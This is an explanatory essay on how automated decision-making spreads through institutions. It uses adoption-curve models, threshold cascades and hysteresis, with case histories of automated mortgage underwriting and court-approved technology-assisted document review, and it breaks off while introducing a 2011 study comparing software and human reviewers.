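# Does automated decision-making spread through institutions gradually or in sudden jumps?

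## What would count as a sudden shift in automation?

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to decide a case, or to sort or score cases in a way that largely settles the outcome. Lenders use it to approve mortgages, and law firms use it to pick out the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. Trading firms, courts and public agencies also use it. They adopted these systems at very different speeds, and it isn't obvious why. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, approved software-assisted document review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), but an article on ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site, described the uptake that followed as "remarkably slow". By contrast, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that the use of mortgage software "rose sharply" in a single year, 1998.

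To tell whether automation spreads gradually or in jumps, we first need to know what a jump would look like in the figures. This is difficult because even gradual growth usually has a steep stretch in the middle.

### Which systems count

Some systems make the decision themselves. For example, a website may refuse a credit application within minutes without anyone at the lender looking at it. Other systems only recommend a decision. One is Loan Prospector, which Freddie Mac released in 1995. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders. Loan Prospector is an example of automated underwriting, which is software that recommends whether to approve a loan. It returned "accept" or "caution" for most applications, and a human underwriter (the person who judges whether a loan is safe to make) then had to review those marked "caution".

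Other systems rank items, as in technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding. The software learns from lawyers' decisions on sample documents and then ranks or classifies the rest, so the lawyers can read the highest-ranked documents first and may never open the lowest-ranked ones.

Some software only moves a procedure online. If a court takes claims through a web form but a judge still reads and decides each one, only the way the court receives claims has changed. Online dispute resolution, the handling of disputes over the internet, includes many such procedures, so growth in its caseload is not necessarily growth in automated decision-making.

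Recommendations that people nearly always follow are hard to classify, a problem lawyers have also faced. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Europe's data protection authorities considered a decision still subject to this rule if a human reviewer rubber-stamps every score. In 2023 the EU's top court went further, ruling in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank using it "draws strongly" on it. The phrase "largely settles the outcome" in the definition above follows similar reasoning, but the definition also covers things other than decisions about people, such as the ranking of documents.

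A shift in automation can be hard to date. A system that recommends decisions can begin, in effect, to make them if staff stop overruling it, even when the institution buys no new software and adopts no new rule. A survey that asks firms which software they own would miss this change.

### Having a system and relying on it

Here, an institution is any organisation that decides cases, such as a bank, law firm, exchange, court or agency. *Adoption* is whether an institution uses a system at all, and *depth of use* is the share of its decisions that go through the system. Comin and Mestieri (2013) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that traditional studies record only adoption, so a company counts as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They add that firm-level surveys rarely collect data on how intensively firms use a technology.

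Decades can pass between an institution's first use of an automated system and its full use. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, gives the example of the automatic telephone switchboard, which dates from the 1880s. AT&T installed it sparingly at first, and the number of human operators peaked at about 180,000 in the 1930s. The last hand-operated board in the United States closed in 1991. A measure based on firms would count AT&T as an adopter from its first automatic board, while one based on calls would show a change that took most of a century.

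The two measures can give very different results for the same year, as they did for mortgages in 1997. At the end of that year, 54% of the lenders that closed loans in their own name used automated underwriting, according to *The Evolution of the Mortgage Origination Process* (Chaudhary and Hayre, 1999), a research note from the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. But only 9% of the loans Fannie Mae bought in 1997 had gone through its own system, Desktop Underwriter, according to its annual reports, as tabulated by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. The sharp rise in Fannie Mae's share came mostly in 1998, after more than half of these lenders had already adopted automated underwriting.

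The share of decisions run through software also doesn't show how many the software settles without a person. Chaudhary and Hayre note that the systems were immediately approving only 50–60% of applications and passing the rest to people. A lender that ran every application through the software would therefore have had full depth of use, even though the software settled little more than half of the cases. The two companies expected new releases to raise immediate approvals to 80–90%, which would have moved many loan decisions from people to software without adding an adopter.

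Raw counts are a worse measure. The early totals included some loans that never closed and some that lenders already held and were only evaluating. Counts also rise when business is good. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Automated Underwriting Dominant in 2003, but GSE Systems Gain Little Market Share* reported that the two companies' systems handled record numbers of applications in 2003, while their share of the market changed relatively little.

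Automation can also be measured by the value of the decisions. If a bank automates 900 loans of $10,000 each and leaves its staff 100 loans of $1 million each, the software handles 90% of the decisions but only about 8% of the money. The first number matters more to someone worried about how the bank treats ordinary customers, and the second to someone worried about its solvency. The share of decisions is the best guide to how fast machines replace human judgment, but often only adoption figures exist, and those can show a jump only in adoption.

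### Why institutions switch when they do

Institutions don't all switch at once, because each has its own *threshold*, the level of cost, legal certainty or adoption by others at which it switches. In American Banker's *Pushes by Fannie and Freddie Transforming Business*, a Freddie Mac director said, "The whole marketplace doesn't move at one time", adding that some lenders were still using yellow legal pads and fax machines. A *cascade* happens when one institution's adoption pushes others past their thresholds, and their adoption pushes still others past theirs.

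Several things could push many institutions past their thresholds at the same time. A *cost shock* is a sudden change in the relative cost of human and automated decisions, including one caused by a surge in work that staff cannot absorb, such as the refinancing boom of 1998. A *legal trigger* is a ruling, statute or regulation that permits, requires, restricts or forbids an automated method, such as Peck's opinion, which permitted one. A *gatekeeper* is a dominant buyer, exchange, regulator or platform whose choice of system changes what everyone dealing with it must do. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were gatekeepers because lenders had to use their systems to sell them certain loans.

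The use of automation can jump without a jump in anything else. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, distinguish a direct tip, where gradual change in a variable leads to a jump in that same variable, from a contextual tip, where gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in another. Software that gets a little cheaper every year could produce a contextual tip if many institutions would adopt it at nearly the same price.

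A shift can be sudden without being permanent. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), written about the climate and social change, treats abruptness, self-perpetuation and irreversibility as separate qualities that often occur together but need not. The word "jump" refers only to abruptness. Whether a jump can be undone depends on *hysteresis*, the condition in which reversing a change takes a larger push than causing it did. Predicting a jump requires a *leading indicator*, a measurable sign that changes before adoption does.

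### Why gradual growth can look sudden

Cumulative adoption usually follows an *S-curve*, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The classic case is hybrid corn in the United States. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) shows that the share of acreage planted with hybrids traced an S almost everywhere, and summarises each region's curve by its starting date, slope and ceiling (the level at which growth stopped). Adoption and depth of use differed here too. Almost no farmer planted all of the corn acreage with hybrids at the first trial, so the share of Iowa farmers who had tried the seed was higher than the share of land planted with it.

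The table below gives invented figures for two groups of lenders. Group B faces a ruling or a surge of work in year 4, while group A faces no such event.

| Year | A: share using software | A: gain in points | A: log-odds | B: share using software | B: gain in points | B: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | – | −4 | 0.7% | – | −5.0 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 2.9 | −3 | 1.1% | 0.4 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 7.2 | −2 | 1.8% | 0.7 | −4.0 |
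| 4 | 26.9% | 15.0 | −1 | 11.9% | 10.1 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 0 | 18.2% | 6.3 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1 | 26.9% | 8.7 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 2 | 37.8% | 10.9 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 3 | 50.0% | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 4 | 62.2% | 12.2 | 0.5 |

In group A, the share of lenders using software rose from 12% in year 3 to 73% in year 6, though no event caused the rise. Someone who saw only those two figures would very likely have looked for one. Group B did have an event, but its share rose only 10 points that year, less than it rose in years 7, 8 and 9, when there was no event. Percentage points are therefore the wrong unit for identifying a jump.

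### The log-odds test

The log-odds columns show the difference between the groups more clearly. The odds are the share that has adopted, x, divided by the share that has not, 1−x, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1−x)). The log-odds rise by exactly 1 every year in group A, while in group B they rise by 0.5 a year except in year 4, when they rise by 2.

The straight line comes from an assumption about the *hazard rate*, which is the chance that an institution which has not yet adopted does so in the next period. The economist Edwin Mansfield suggested in 1961 that this chance depends on how many neighbours have already adopted, an idea from the study of epidemics that Sutch (2011) describes in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought*. If the hazard rate is b·x, where b is a constant and x is the share of institutions that have adopted, then x grows at the rate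 b·x·(1−x), because only the share 1−x is left to switch. Growth is slow near the start, when there are few adopters to learn from, and near the end, when few institutions are left to switch. It is fastest when x is one half. The log-odds grow at the growth rate of x divided by x·(1−x), which is b, so this S-curve, called logistic growth, gives a straight line.

A jump is a break from the path that earlier data predicted, and the break is visible in log-odds. The test is to fit a line to the log-odds from before a suspected trigger, extend it, and compare it with the later figures. Group B's first three years point to log-odds of −3.5 in year 4, or a share of 2.9%, but the actual share was 11.9%. After that, the log-odds rise at their old rate, and the group stays three years ahead of where it would have been. A trigger might instead leave the level unchanged and make the line steeper from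 then on. That is also a break, but it is a faster rise rather than a jump.

The first problem with real data is the ceiling, because the formula above assumes that everyone eventually adopts. Fannie Mae's reported share went from 9% in 1997 to 22%, 39% and then 56% in 2000, and afterwards hovered around 60%. With a ceiling of 100%, the yearly steps in log-odds are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, which looks like growth that slowed from the start. With a ceiling of 65%, the formula becomes ln(x/(0.65−x)) and the steps are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.4, which is close to steady growth that sped up in the last year. Nobody knew the ceiling at the time. Freddie Mac had projected that its own system would level off at 80 to 85% of its loans, but it ended up near 60%. This was partly because both companies agreed to buy loans that some big lenders had assessed with other software, so the lower ceiling didn't mean less automation.

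The same series also includes only one year before 1998, which is too little to establish an earlier trend. The rise was fast, but these annual figures alone can't show that it departed from such a trend.

Changes in log-odds can also mislead when shares are small. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.7, as much as going from 50% to 67%. But in a survey of 200 firms, going from 1% to 2% means going from two firms to four, which could easily be chance.

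The straight line may also be the wrong baseline. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, a study of about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, found that technologies do not spread logistically when depth of use is measured. If so, the log-odds of depth could bend without any event causing it. A slow curve away from the line is therefore weak evidence of a sudden shift, while a sharp change close to a dated event is much stronger evidence.

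The opposite mistake is to miss a shock because the adoption curve looks smooth. Sutch argues that the 1936 drought was such a shock for hybrid corn. In this account, the drought revealed that one hybrid variety withstood dry conditions, the extra seed sales of 1937 and 1938 paid for research into better varieties, and those varieties won over the remaining farmers. Meyers and Rhode, in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, reply that there is little statistical evidence that drought tolerance drove farmers' decisions. The national adoption curve is the same gradual S-curve under either account, so its shape can't settle the argument. That requires finer evidence, such as a comparison of districts that the drought hit with districts that it missed.

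Document review, mortgage underwriting, stock trading and online dispute resolution are useful histories because each has legal and cost events with known dates and at least some adoption data. They aren't a random sample, since they leave out automation that spread gradually without a ruling or crisis and that nobody measured. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often automation arrives in jumps, and they probably make triggers look more common than they are.

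## Why might adoption jump rather than climb?

Economists and sociologists have several explanations for when institutions adopt a new system. Some predict a gradual S-curve, some a jump, and some either one, depending on quantities that are hard to measure.

### Differences in size

The simplest explanation assumes that institutions ignore each other. Suppose that underwriting software costs $50,000 a year and saves a lender $10 on every loan. It pays for itself only at lenders that make at least 5,000 loans a year. If the price falls to $30,000, lenders that make between 3,000 and 5,000 loans will adopt it too. Where there are a few very large lenders, many mid-sized ones and a few very small ones, a steadily falling price produces an S-curve, because the software becomes worthwhile for the few large lenders first, then for the many mid-sized ones, and finally for the few small ones.

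In what economists call the probit model, people adopt a technology once it becomes profitable for them. Paul David used this model to explain how mechanical reapers spread among American farms, on the hypothesis that a reaper was profitable only on farms above a certain size. Late adopters in this model already know about the technology, whereas in Mansfield's epidemic model they adopt late because few of their neighbours have adopted yet.

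Suppose a system's benefit follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve across institutions, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in some unit of money. Each institution adopts the system if the cost is no higher than its benefit. Adoption is then 2% at a cost of 70, 16% at 60 and 50% at 50, and cutting the cost by one unit never adds more than about 4 percentage points.

Even this model can produce a jump. If the cost falls from 60 to 50 in a single year, adoption rises from 16% to 50%. If the institutions are nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 1 rather than 10, adoption rises from 2% to 98% as the cost slowly falls from 52 to 48. But adoption depends only on the current cost, so if the cost rose again, adoption would fall back along the same curve.

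The probit model also predicts that the largest institutions adopt first. Rhode (1995) checked this against new data on early buyers of reapers and found surprisingly many small farms among them. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaping had developed, so one farm no longer had to bear the whole cost of a machine. The same could easily happen with software. If a vendor charges by the document or loan application, a small firm faces no large fixed cost, and size may be a poor predictor of who switches first.

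### Waiting for others to move

Sometimes the value of a choice depends on how many others have made it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this with 100 people in a square who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has threshold 1 and will join once one person is rioting, another has threshold 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

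If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second. The riot ends with one rioter instead of 100, even though the two crowds are almost the same.

Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. Then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds, keeping the mean at 25 and varying the standard deviation. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The jump happens because the more varied crowd has enough people with low thresholds to keep the process going.

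Luck also affects the outcome. If each crowd is a random sample of 100 people from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, there is a 37% chance that nobody in it has a threshold of 0, and a further 14% chance that exactly one person does and nobody has a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same population. If courts worked like this, two states with the same kinds of courts could end up with very different levels of automation by chance alone.

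This fragility may come partly from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), a person's chance of joining rises as participation approaches their threshold, so people sometimes join early or drop out. A small amount of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability and allowed groups with too few instigators to start by accident. Institutions also try software for idiosyncratic reasons, such as a free trial or a new partner's enthusiasm, so a single gap in the thresholds probably wouldn't stop a real cascade for long, though a wide gap might.

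### Waiting for a ruling

An institution may also wait because it expects to learn something. Suppose a law firm can buy review software for a nonrefundable $100,000. The software will save $300,000 over its life if courts accept it and nothing if they don't, and the firm thinks the odds are even. Buying now would save $150,000 on average, or $50,000 after subtracting the price.

But suppose a court will settle the question in a year, and a year's delay would cost the firm $40,000 in savings. If the firm waits, half the time it buys the software and comes out $160,000 ahead, and half the time it spends nothing. Waiting is worth $80,000 on average, which is more than buying now, even though buying now would also make money on average. Economists call this chance to wait a *real option*. In this example, the firm should buy before the ruling only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above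 71%.

When a court approves an automated method, every firm that was holding back because of legal doubt has reason to buy it at once. Adoption then jumps, even though no firm has copied another. The size of the jump depends on how many firms were waiting and how much doubt the ruling removes. A ruling might leave most of the doubt in place, for example because other judges are free to disagree with it, and Peck's 2012 opinion may have done so.

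Waiting can also make sense when the law is clear. If the software gets much cheaper or better every year, it may be worth waiting for next year's version, which slows adoption without leading to a sudden jump later.

### Compatibility and gatekeepers

Some systems are worth more when others use compatible ones. A court gains little from electronic filing if most lawyers still send paper. Early adopters pay the full cost for a small gain, so adoption can stall for years and then speed up once there are enough users. But if users split evenly between two systems that can't exchange files, each new user benefits only half of the others.

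A gatekeeper can cut out the slow early stage, because all the lenders who sell to a big mortgage buyer face its new requirement on the same day. Adoption should then jump among those lenders after the requirement takes effect, but not among lenders who sell elsewhere. In a cascade, those other lenders would eventually adopt too. However, a gatekeeper might require a system only after most institutions already have it. The requirement would then come while adoption was already rising quickly, and would look like the cause of the rise.

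### Copying for legitimacy

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that, to look legitimate and reduce uncertainty, organisations copy whatever is common among their peers, whether or not it improves their performance. Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, contrast this with copying only peers that are visibly doing well.

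Legitimacy can also make jumps less likely. Rossman (2009), in *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy*, argues that organisations can adopt an innovation without watching their peers if it already fits accepted ideas of proper practice, and copy their peers when it doesn't. If enough unconventional innovations of the same type become popular, their conventions become accepted, and later ones can spread without imitation. On this account, the first risk score in a court system would spread by imitation and could jump, while the tenth might follow an ordinary cost curve.

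If institutions adopt a system for appearances, they may use it for few of their decisions, so adoption would jump while depth of use stayed low. Adoption could also fall as fast as it rose. Institutions sometimes copy earlier adopters because they assume those adopters knew something, and Harris and Topaz (2026) note in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* that a little public information can end a cascade built on that assumption. One well-publicised failure might therefore be enough to make other institutions abandon the system.

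### Who takes the blame

Someone who overrules a computer and is wrong may get in more trouble than someone who followed it. The best evidence on this comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which examines bail decisions in about 131,000 Kentucky cases from 2011 to 2013.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge whether the defendant's points-based risk score was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. The score didn't change, and judges could override the recommendation with a reason as brief as "flight risk". Once the law took effect, lenient decisions rose by 15 to 20 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants,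 with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Albright then looked at cases near the line between moderate (a score of 13) and high (a score of 14). Before the law, defendants just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to have added about 6.2 percentage points. For comparison, 16% of cases that scored 14 got lenient bail.

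The law had also made discussing the risk level compulsory, so part of the effect could have come from judges who hadn't heard it before. Albright estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, and on that basis put the effect of the recommendation alone at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases.

Most of these judges already knew the risk level, so they learned little about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright argues that it made mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant is arrested again, the judge can point out that the release followed the state's recommendation. The results are consistent with this explanation but aren't a direct test of it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought they should go along with the legislature, or to avoid having to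 give a reason for departing from it.

The Kentucky case also suggests how blame could help cause a cascade of adoption between institutions. A bank that is alone in using a scoring system has to answer for its errors by itself, but a bank that uses the same system as every other bank can say it followed normal practice. Extending the case to banks is a guess, since the Kentucky recommendation was backed by a statute and wasn't merely common.

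### The mechanisms in one equation

A single model can represent most of these mechanisms. Suppose adopting costs c and gives each institution its own private benefit, which it would get even if nobody else adopted. Let G(v) be the share of institutions whose private benefit is below v, and let x(t) be the share that has adopted by time t. Adoption by others adds b·x(t) to everyone's benefit.

An institution adopts if its private benefit plus b·x(t) is at least c, which means that its private benefit must be at least c − b·x(t). The share of institutions that meet this condition is

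x(t+1) = 1 − G(c − b·x(t)).

G reflects differences in size, while b reflects compatibility, imitation and shared blame. A price cut, a ruling that removes a legal risk or a gatekeeper's demand lowers c. If b is zero, the model is the probit model. If b is positive, an institution with private benefit v adopts once x reaches (c − v)/b, which is its threshold in Granovetter's sense, so lowering c lowers every threshold at once.

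Whether adoption jumps depends on how many further adoptions each adoption causes. If another 1% of institutions adopt, the private benefit needed to justify adopting falls by 0.01·b. Let g be the density of G at the point where institutions are just deciding, meaning the share of institutions per unit of benefit there. The extra 1% then leads a further 0.01·b·g of institutions to adopt. If b·g is less than 1, each round of followers is smaller than the last and adoption levels off. A small cost cut then has 1/(1 − b·g) times the effect it would have if institutions didn't influence each other. If b·g is greater than 1, each round is larger than the last, and adoption keeps growing until few undecided institutions remain. A gradual fall in cost can therefore cause a jump only if b·g exceeds 1 somewhere on the curve.

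The same bell curve as before, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, has a peak density of about 0.04, so a jump is possible only if b exceeds about 25. The table shows where adoption settles at each cost.

| Cost | No influence (b = 0) | b = 20 | b = 40, cost falling | b = 40, cost rising again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 73 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 70 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 97% |
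| 67 | 4% | 6% | 9% | 99% |
| 66 | 5% | 7% | 99% | 99% |
| 62 | 12% | 23% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 16% | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 58 | 21% | 77% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With b = 20, the peak value of b·g is 0.8. Adoption moves smoothly, but it is up to five times as sensitive to cost as it would be without influence. It rises from 23% to 77% as the cost falls by four units. If the cost fell by one unit a year, this rise would take four years and look much like a jump in a survey taken every five years.

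With b = 40, the low resting point disappears when b·g reaches 1, which happens when the density g is 0.025. This occurs at a private benefit of 59.7, which is 9.7 units above the mean. About 16.7% of institutions have a higher benefit, so the cost at that point is 59.7 + 40 × 0.167, or about 66.3. Once the cost falls below this, adoption can't stay near 17%, and the next resting point is 99%.

The jump takes time, however. Suppose adoption has settled at 9% with a cost of 67, and the cost then drops to 66 and stays there. Repeating the equation gives 20% after ten rounds, 32% after sixteen, 78% after twenty and 98% after twenty-two. Most of the rise comes long after the cost cut that caused it, so an observer might well attribute it to something that happened in round eighteen. A larger cut, from 67 to 60, raises adoption faster, from 9% to 26%, 52%, 86% and 99% in four rounds. The log-odds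 test looks for a break close to a dated event, so it could miss a jump with a small trigger, where the line might only bend slowly upwards.

In the model, incompatible systems can prevent a jump. If b is 40 but users split evenly between two systems and gain only from others on the same one, the effective b is 20, and there is no jump as long as the split stays even.

The model simplifies a lot by assuming that every institution responds equally to every other one and that b is the same for all of them. For some technologies, b could be negative. For example, a trading firm that profits from being faster than its rivals gains less as they catch up, which would flatten the curve.

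### Why a jump can be hard to undo

The last column of the table shows hysteresis. With b = 40, adoption reaches 17% as the cost falls to about 66, then jumps to nearly 100%. Raising the cost back to 67 has almost no effect, because each institution now gets a benefit of nearly 40 from the others. Adoption slips to 83% as the cost rises to about 73.7, more than seven units above where the jump occurred, and then collapses to about 1%.

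For any cost between about 66 and 74, adoption can therefore be either low or high, depending on its history. At a cost of 70, 3% of lenders could be using a system in one country and 97% in another, even if the two countries had the same lenders and prices. A temporary shock can also have a permanent effect. If a subsidy cut the cost from 70 to 60 for a few years, long enough for adoption to reach 99%, adoption would settle at 97% after the subsidy ended. With b = 20, it would fall back to 3%.

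Influence between institutions is only one source of hysteresis. An institution that has already paid to install software and retrain its staff will keep using it as long as it saves more than it costs to run, even if it wouldn't buy it again today. It may also have lost the people who used to do the work by hand. This kind of hysteresis also occurs in a probit model, where institutions don't influence each other, so an institution keeping its software after prices rise isn't evidence of a cascade.

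Before a jump of this type, adoption takes longer and longer to settle after each small disturbance. A later section tests statistical early-warning signals based on this slowdown.

### Two models from 2026

Almirall and colleagues simulated 1,000 firms over 100 periods. Each firm sees only its neighbours in a network, an average of four in the main runs. Traditional firms grow in value by an average of 15% a period, and digital firms by an average of 150%. Firms start with different thresholds, and 1% start out digital. The main experiment compared three rules for switching to digital.

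| When a firm switches | Typical final adoption | Periods from 10% to 50% | Runs with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fixed chance each period, whatever others do | 50% | 83 | 0% |
| When enough of its neighbours are digital | 1% | – | 0% |
| When enough of the neighbours worth more than it are digital | 90% | 19 | 99% |

To count as a cascade, a run had to reach 50% adoption, get from 10% to 50% in at most 45 periods, and gain at least two percentage points in some single period. Only copying the winners produced a cascade. Crowd-copying is enough for a jump in the combined equation but not in the simulation because the starting conditions differ. In the simulation, the thresholds average 0.7 and costs don't fall, so very few firms see enough digital neighbours to adopt. In the equation, falling costs lead more institutions to adopt until there are enough adopters to bring in the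 rest.

Cascades also depended heavily on which firms went first. In one type of network, a cascade occurred in 86% of runs when the first digital firms held the best-connected positions, compared with 47% when they were placed at random and 16% when they sat together in one cluster. Differences in receptiveness mattered too. Cascades occurred in 20% of runs when all firms had the same threshold, and in 86% when 5% of firms were much more receptive but the average threshold was unchanged. When Almirall and colleagues matched the size of the threshold changes to make the comparison fairer, making every firm somewhat more receptive did better than making a few much more receptive in three out of four cases.

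Some results depend heavily on the assumptions. Cascades disappeared when digital firms grew only 1.5 times as fast as the others, and were rare when they grew twice as fast. With four neighbours per firm, cascades also disappeared if a firm needed to see at least two successful digital neighbours before switching. With 20 or 50 neighbours, cascades could occur under this stricter rule, but only with a larger group of initial adopters. At 100 neighbours or more, they vanished even under the original rule. Almirall and colleagues link this to the limited number of peers people can keep track of, but the reason may just be that a firm with many neighbours sees roughly the average of the whole population, which starts out almost entirely traditional.

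The model is deliberately set at the edge of the region where cascades happen, so that differences show up, and it isn't fitted to data on any real firms. It also fits lenders better than courts or public agencies, because lenders can see which rivals are growing, while courts and agencies have no market value for others to compare with their own.

Harris and Topaz model the people inside one institution. Each member has a threshold for joining a harmful practice, and feels pressure from the rules and from colleagues who already take part. They assume that nobody would join without colleagues' influence and that nobody who joins ever stops. They prove that the institution can withstand any shock that pushes up to k people into the practice if, and only if, no member's k most influential colleagues could together push that member over the threshold. They don't apply the model to automation,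 but a natural case is an agency where staff stop checking a computer's scores once they see colleagues doing the same.

For large institutions, they derive a condition of the same form as b·g > 1. The strength of peer influence, multiplied by the density of members whose thresholds are close to zero, must exceed 1 for a tiny disturbance to grow. This condition covers only the starting point, so testing it alone can miss a jump. In the worked example above, b·g at zero adoption is about 0.4 when the cost is 66, yet adoption still reaches 99%, because some institutions adopt without any prompting and push the rest to the steep part of the curve.

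Harris and Topaz also show that whether an institution tips depends on who listens to whom. In one example, a group that would cascade by itself (with a value of 1.3) is stable when it mixes evenly with a more resistant group (0.6), because the average, 0.95, is below 1. Once about 65% of each group's influence stays within the group, the whole institution tips. By the same logic, an agency that is stable while its departments mix could tip after a reorganisation separates them, even if nobody's views change.

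None of this rests on measurements of real institutions. Harris and Topaz say the "binding constraint" on using their results is estimating thresholds and influence from institutional data. The combined equation has the same problem, because the values of 20 and 40 for b are invented. Finding the real value for mortgage lenders would require estimating how much a lender's gain from the software rises when other lenders adopt it, separately from the effects of everything else that changed in the same year.

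## Did court approval bring automated document review into use?

If legal doubt is what keeps institutions from automating, a ruling that removes the doubt should bring a rush of adoption. Document review in American lawsuits is a good test of this. Peck wrote in October 2011 that many lawyers and their clients appeared to be waiting for a judge to approve predictive coding. Four months later, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Peck (2012) approved it and told lawyers they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig".

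The American law firm Faegre Drinker suggested in *Leading Federal Court Decision Opens Doors to Wider Use of Computer-Assisted Review* (2012) that the decision might well lead to broader acceptance. Ralph Losey, one of the defendant's lawyers in the case, expected a flood of new users, but later judged in *The Legal Profession's Remarkable Slow Adoption of Predictive Coding* that the ruling had encouraged "the Bench, but not the Bar", meaning judges but not lawyers.

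### Discovery and its cost

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The side that receives a request searches its own records, hands over what matches, and holds back privileged material such as advice from its lawyers. It normally pays for the search.

Email made document review far more expensive because people keep so much of it. In Da Silva Moore, a sex discrimination suit by five women against an advertising group, the files of about thirty employees came to roughly three million documents. The defendant MSL, a public relations firm, estimated review at $5 a document, so reading everything would have cost about $15 million.

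Lawyers usually narrow such collections with keyword searches, which work badly. In Da Silva Moore, the word "training" alone produced 165,208 hits. In a 1985 experiment that Peck cites, lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found 20%.

The most detailed cost figures come from RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study of 57 large document productions by eight very large companies. About 8 cents of every dollar went to collecting files, 19 cents to processing them (removing duplicates, for example) and 73 cents to review. Outside law firms received about 70% of the total. RAND warns that its companies and cases aren't a representative sample.

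RAND also looked at whether people could read faster. The most optimistic claim was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader can skim about 600 words in that time and understand about half of them. People also disagree about what they have read. In one experiment that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions judged the same 28,000 documents, grouped into 12,000 families. One team marked 23% of the families as responsive to the request, and another marked 54%.

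### How technology-assisted review works

The procedure that Peck approved in Da Silva Moore is a typical early version of technology-assisted review:

1. MSL's lawyers took a random sample of 2,399 emails and marked each one relevant or not.
2. They added documents that they had picked by judgment or found with keywords, including about 4,000 from the plaintiffs' keywords. Together these formed the "seed set".
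3. The software would learn from the seed set and give every email a score from 0 to 100, with the likeliest to be relevant at the top.
4. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers would check at least 500 more documents, and the software would adjust its scores. If the scores hadn't settled by then, there would be more rounds.
5. The lawyers would then read another random sample of 2,399, this time from the documents the software had rejected, to see what it had missed.

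The sample size comes from the standard formula for estimating a share to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, which gives 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401 documents. The number is slightly lower for a finite collection, but it is almost the same for one million documents as for three million. Relevant documents are usually rare, however. If one email in 100 is relevant, the first sample contains only about 24 relevant ones, which is too few for the software to learn much from, so the lawyers added documents found in other ways.

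*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, and *precision* is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Suppose the lawyers in a three-million-document case hand over the 40,000 documents with the highest scores, and 32,000 of these are relevant. Precision is 80%. To calculate recall, they need to estimate how many relevant documents are among the 2,960,000 left behind. If their final sample of 2,399 contains 12 relevant documents, they have probably missed about 14,800, and recall is 32,000 ÷ 46,800, or 68%. Because the estimate rests on only 12 documents, chance alone could put the true recall anywhere between about 55% and 81%.

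This makes it hard to decide in advance when to stop. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the top 40,000 documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody would know how many relevant documents lay below the cut-off until the software had scored the collection.

A later method, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. The software keeps showing reviewers the documents it currently rates most likely to be relevant, and learns from each of their decisions, until they have seen substantially all the relevant ones. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that can start from a short query or a single relevant document.

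### The comparison with human reviewers

Judges and lawyers who argued that software was good enough relied heavily on one study, Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011). It used results from a 2009 exercise run by the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government programme for testing search methods. Organisers gave teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, along with a mock lawsuit and seven document requests.

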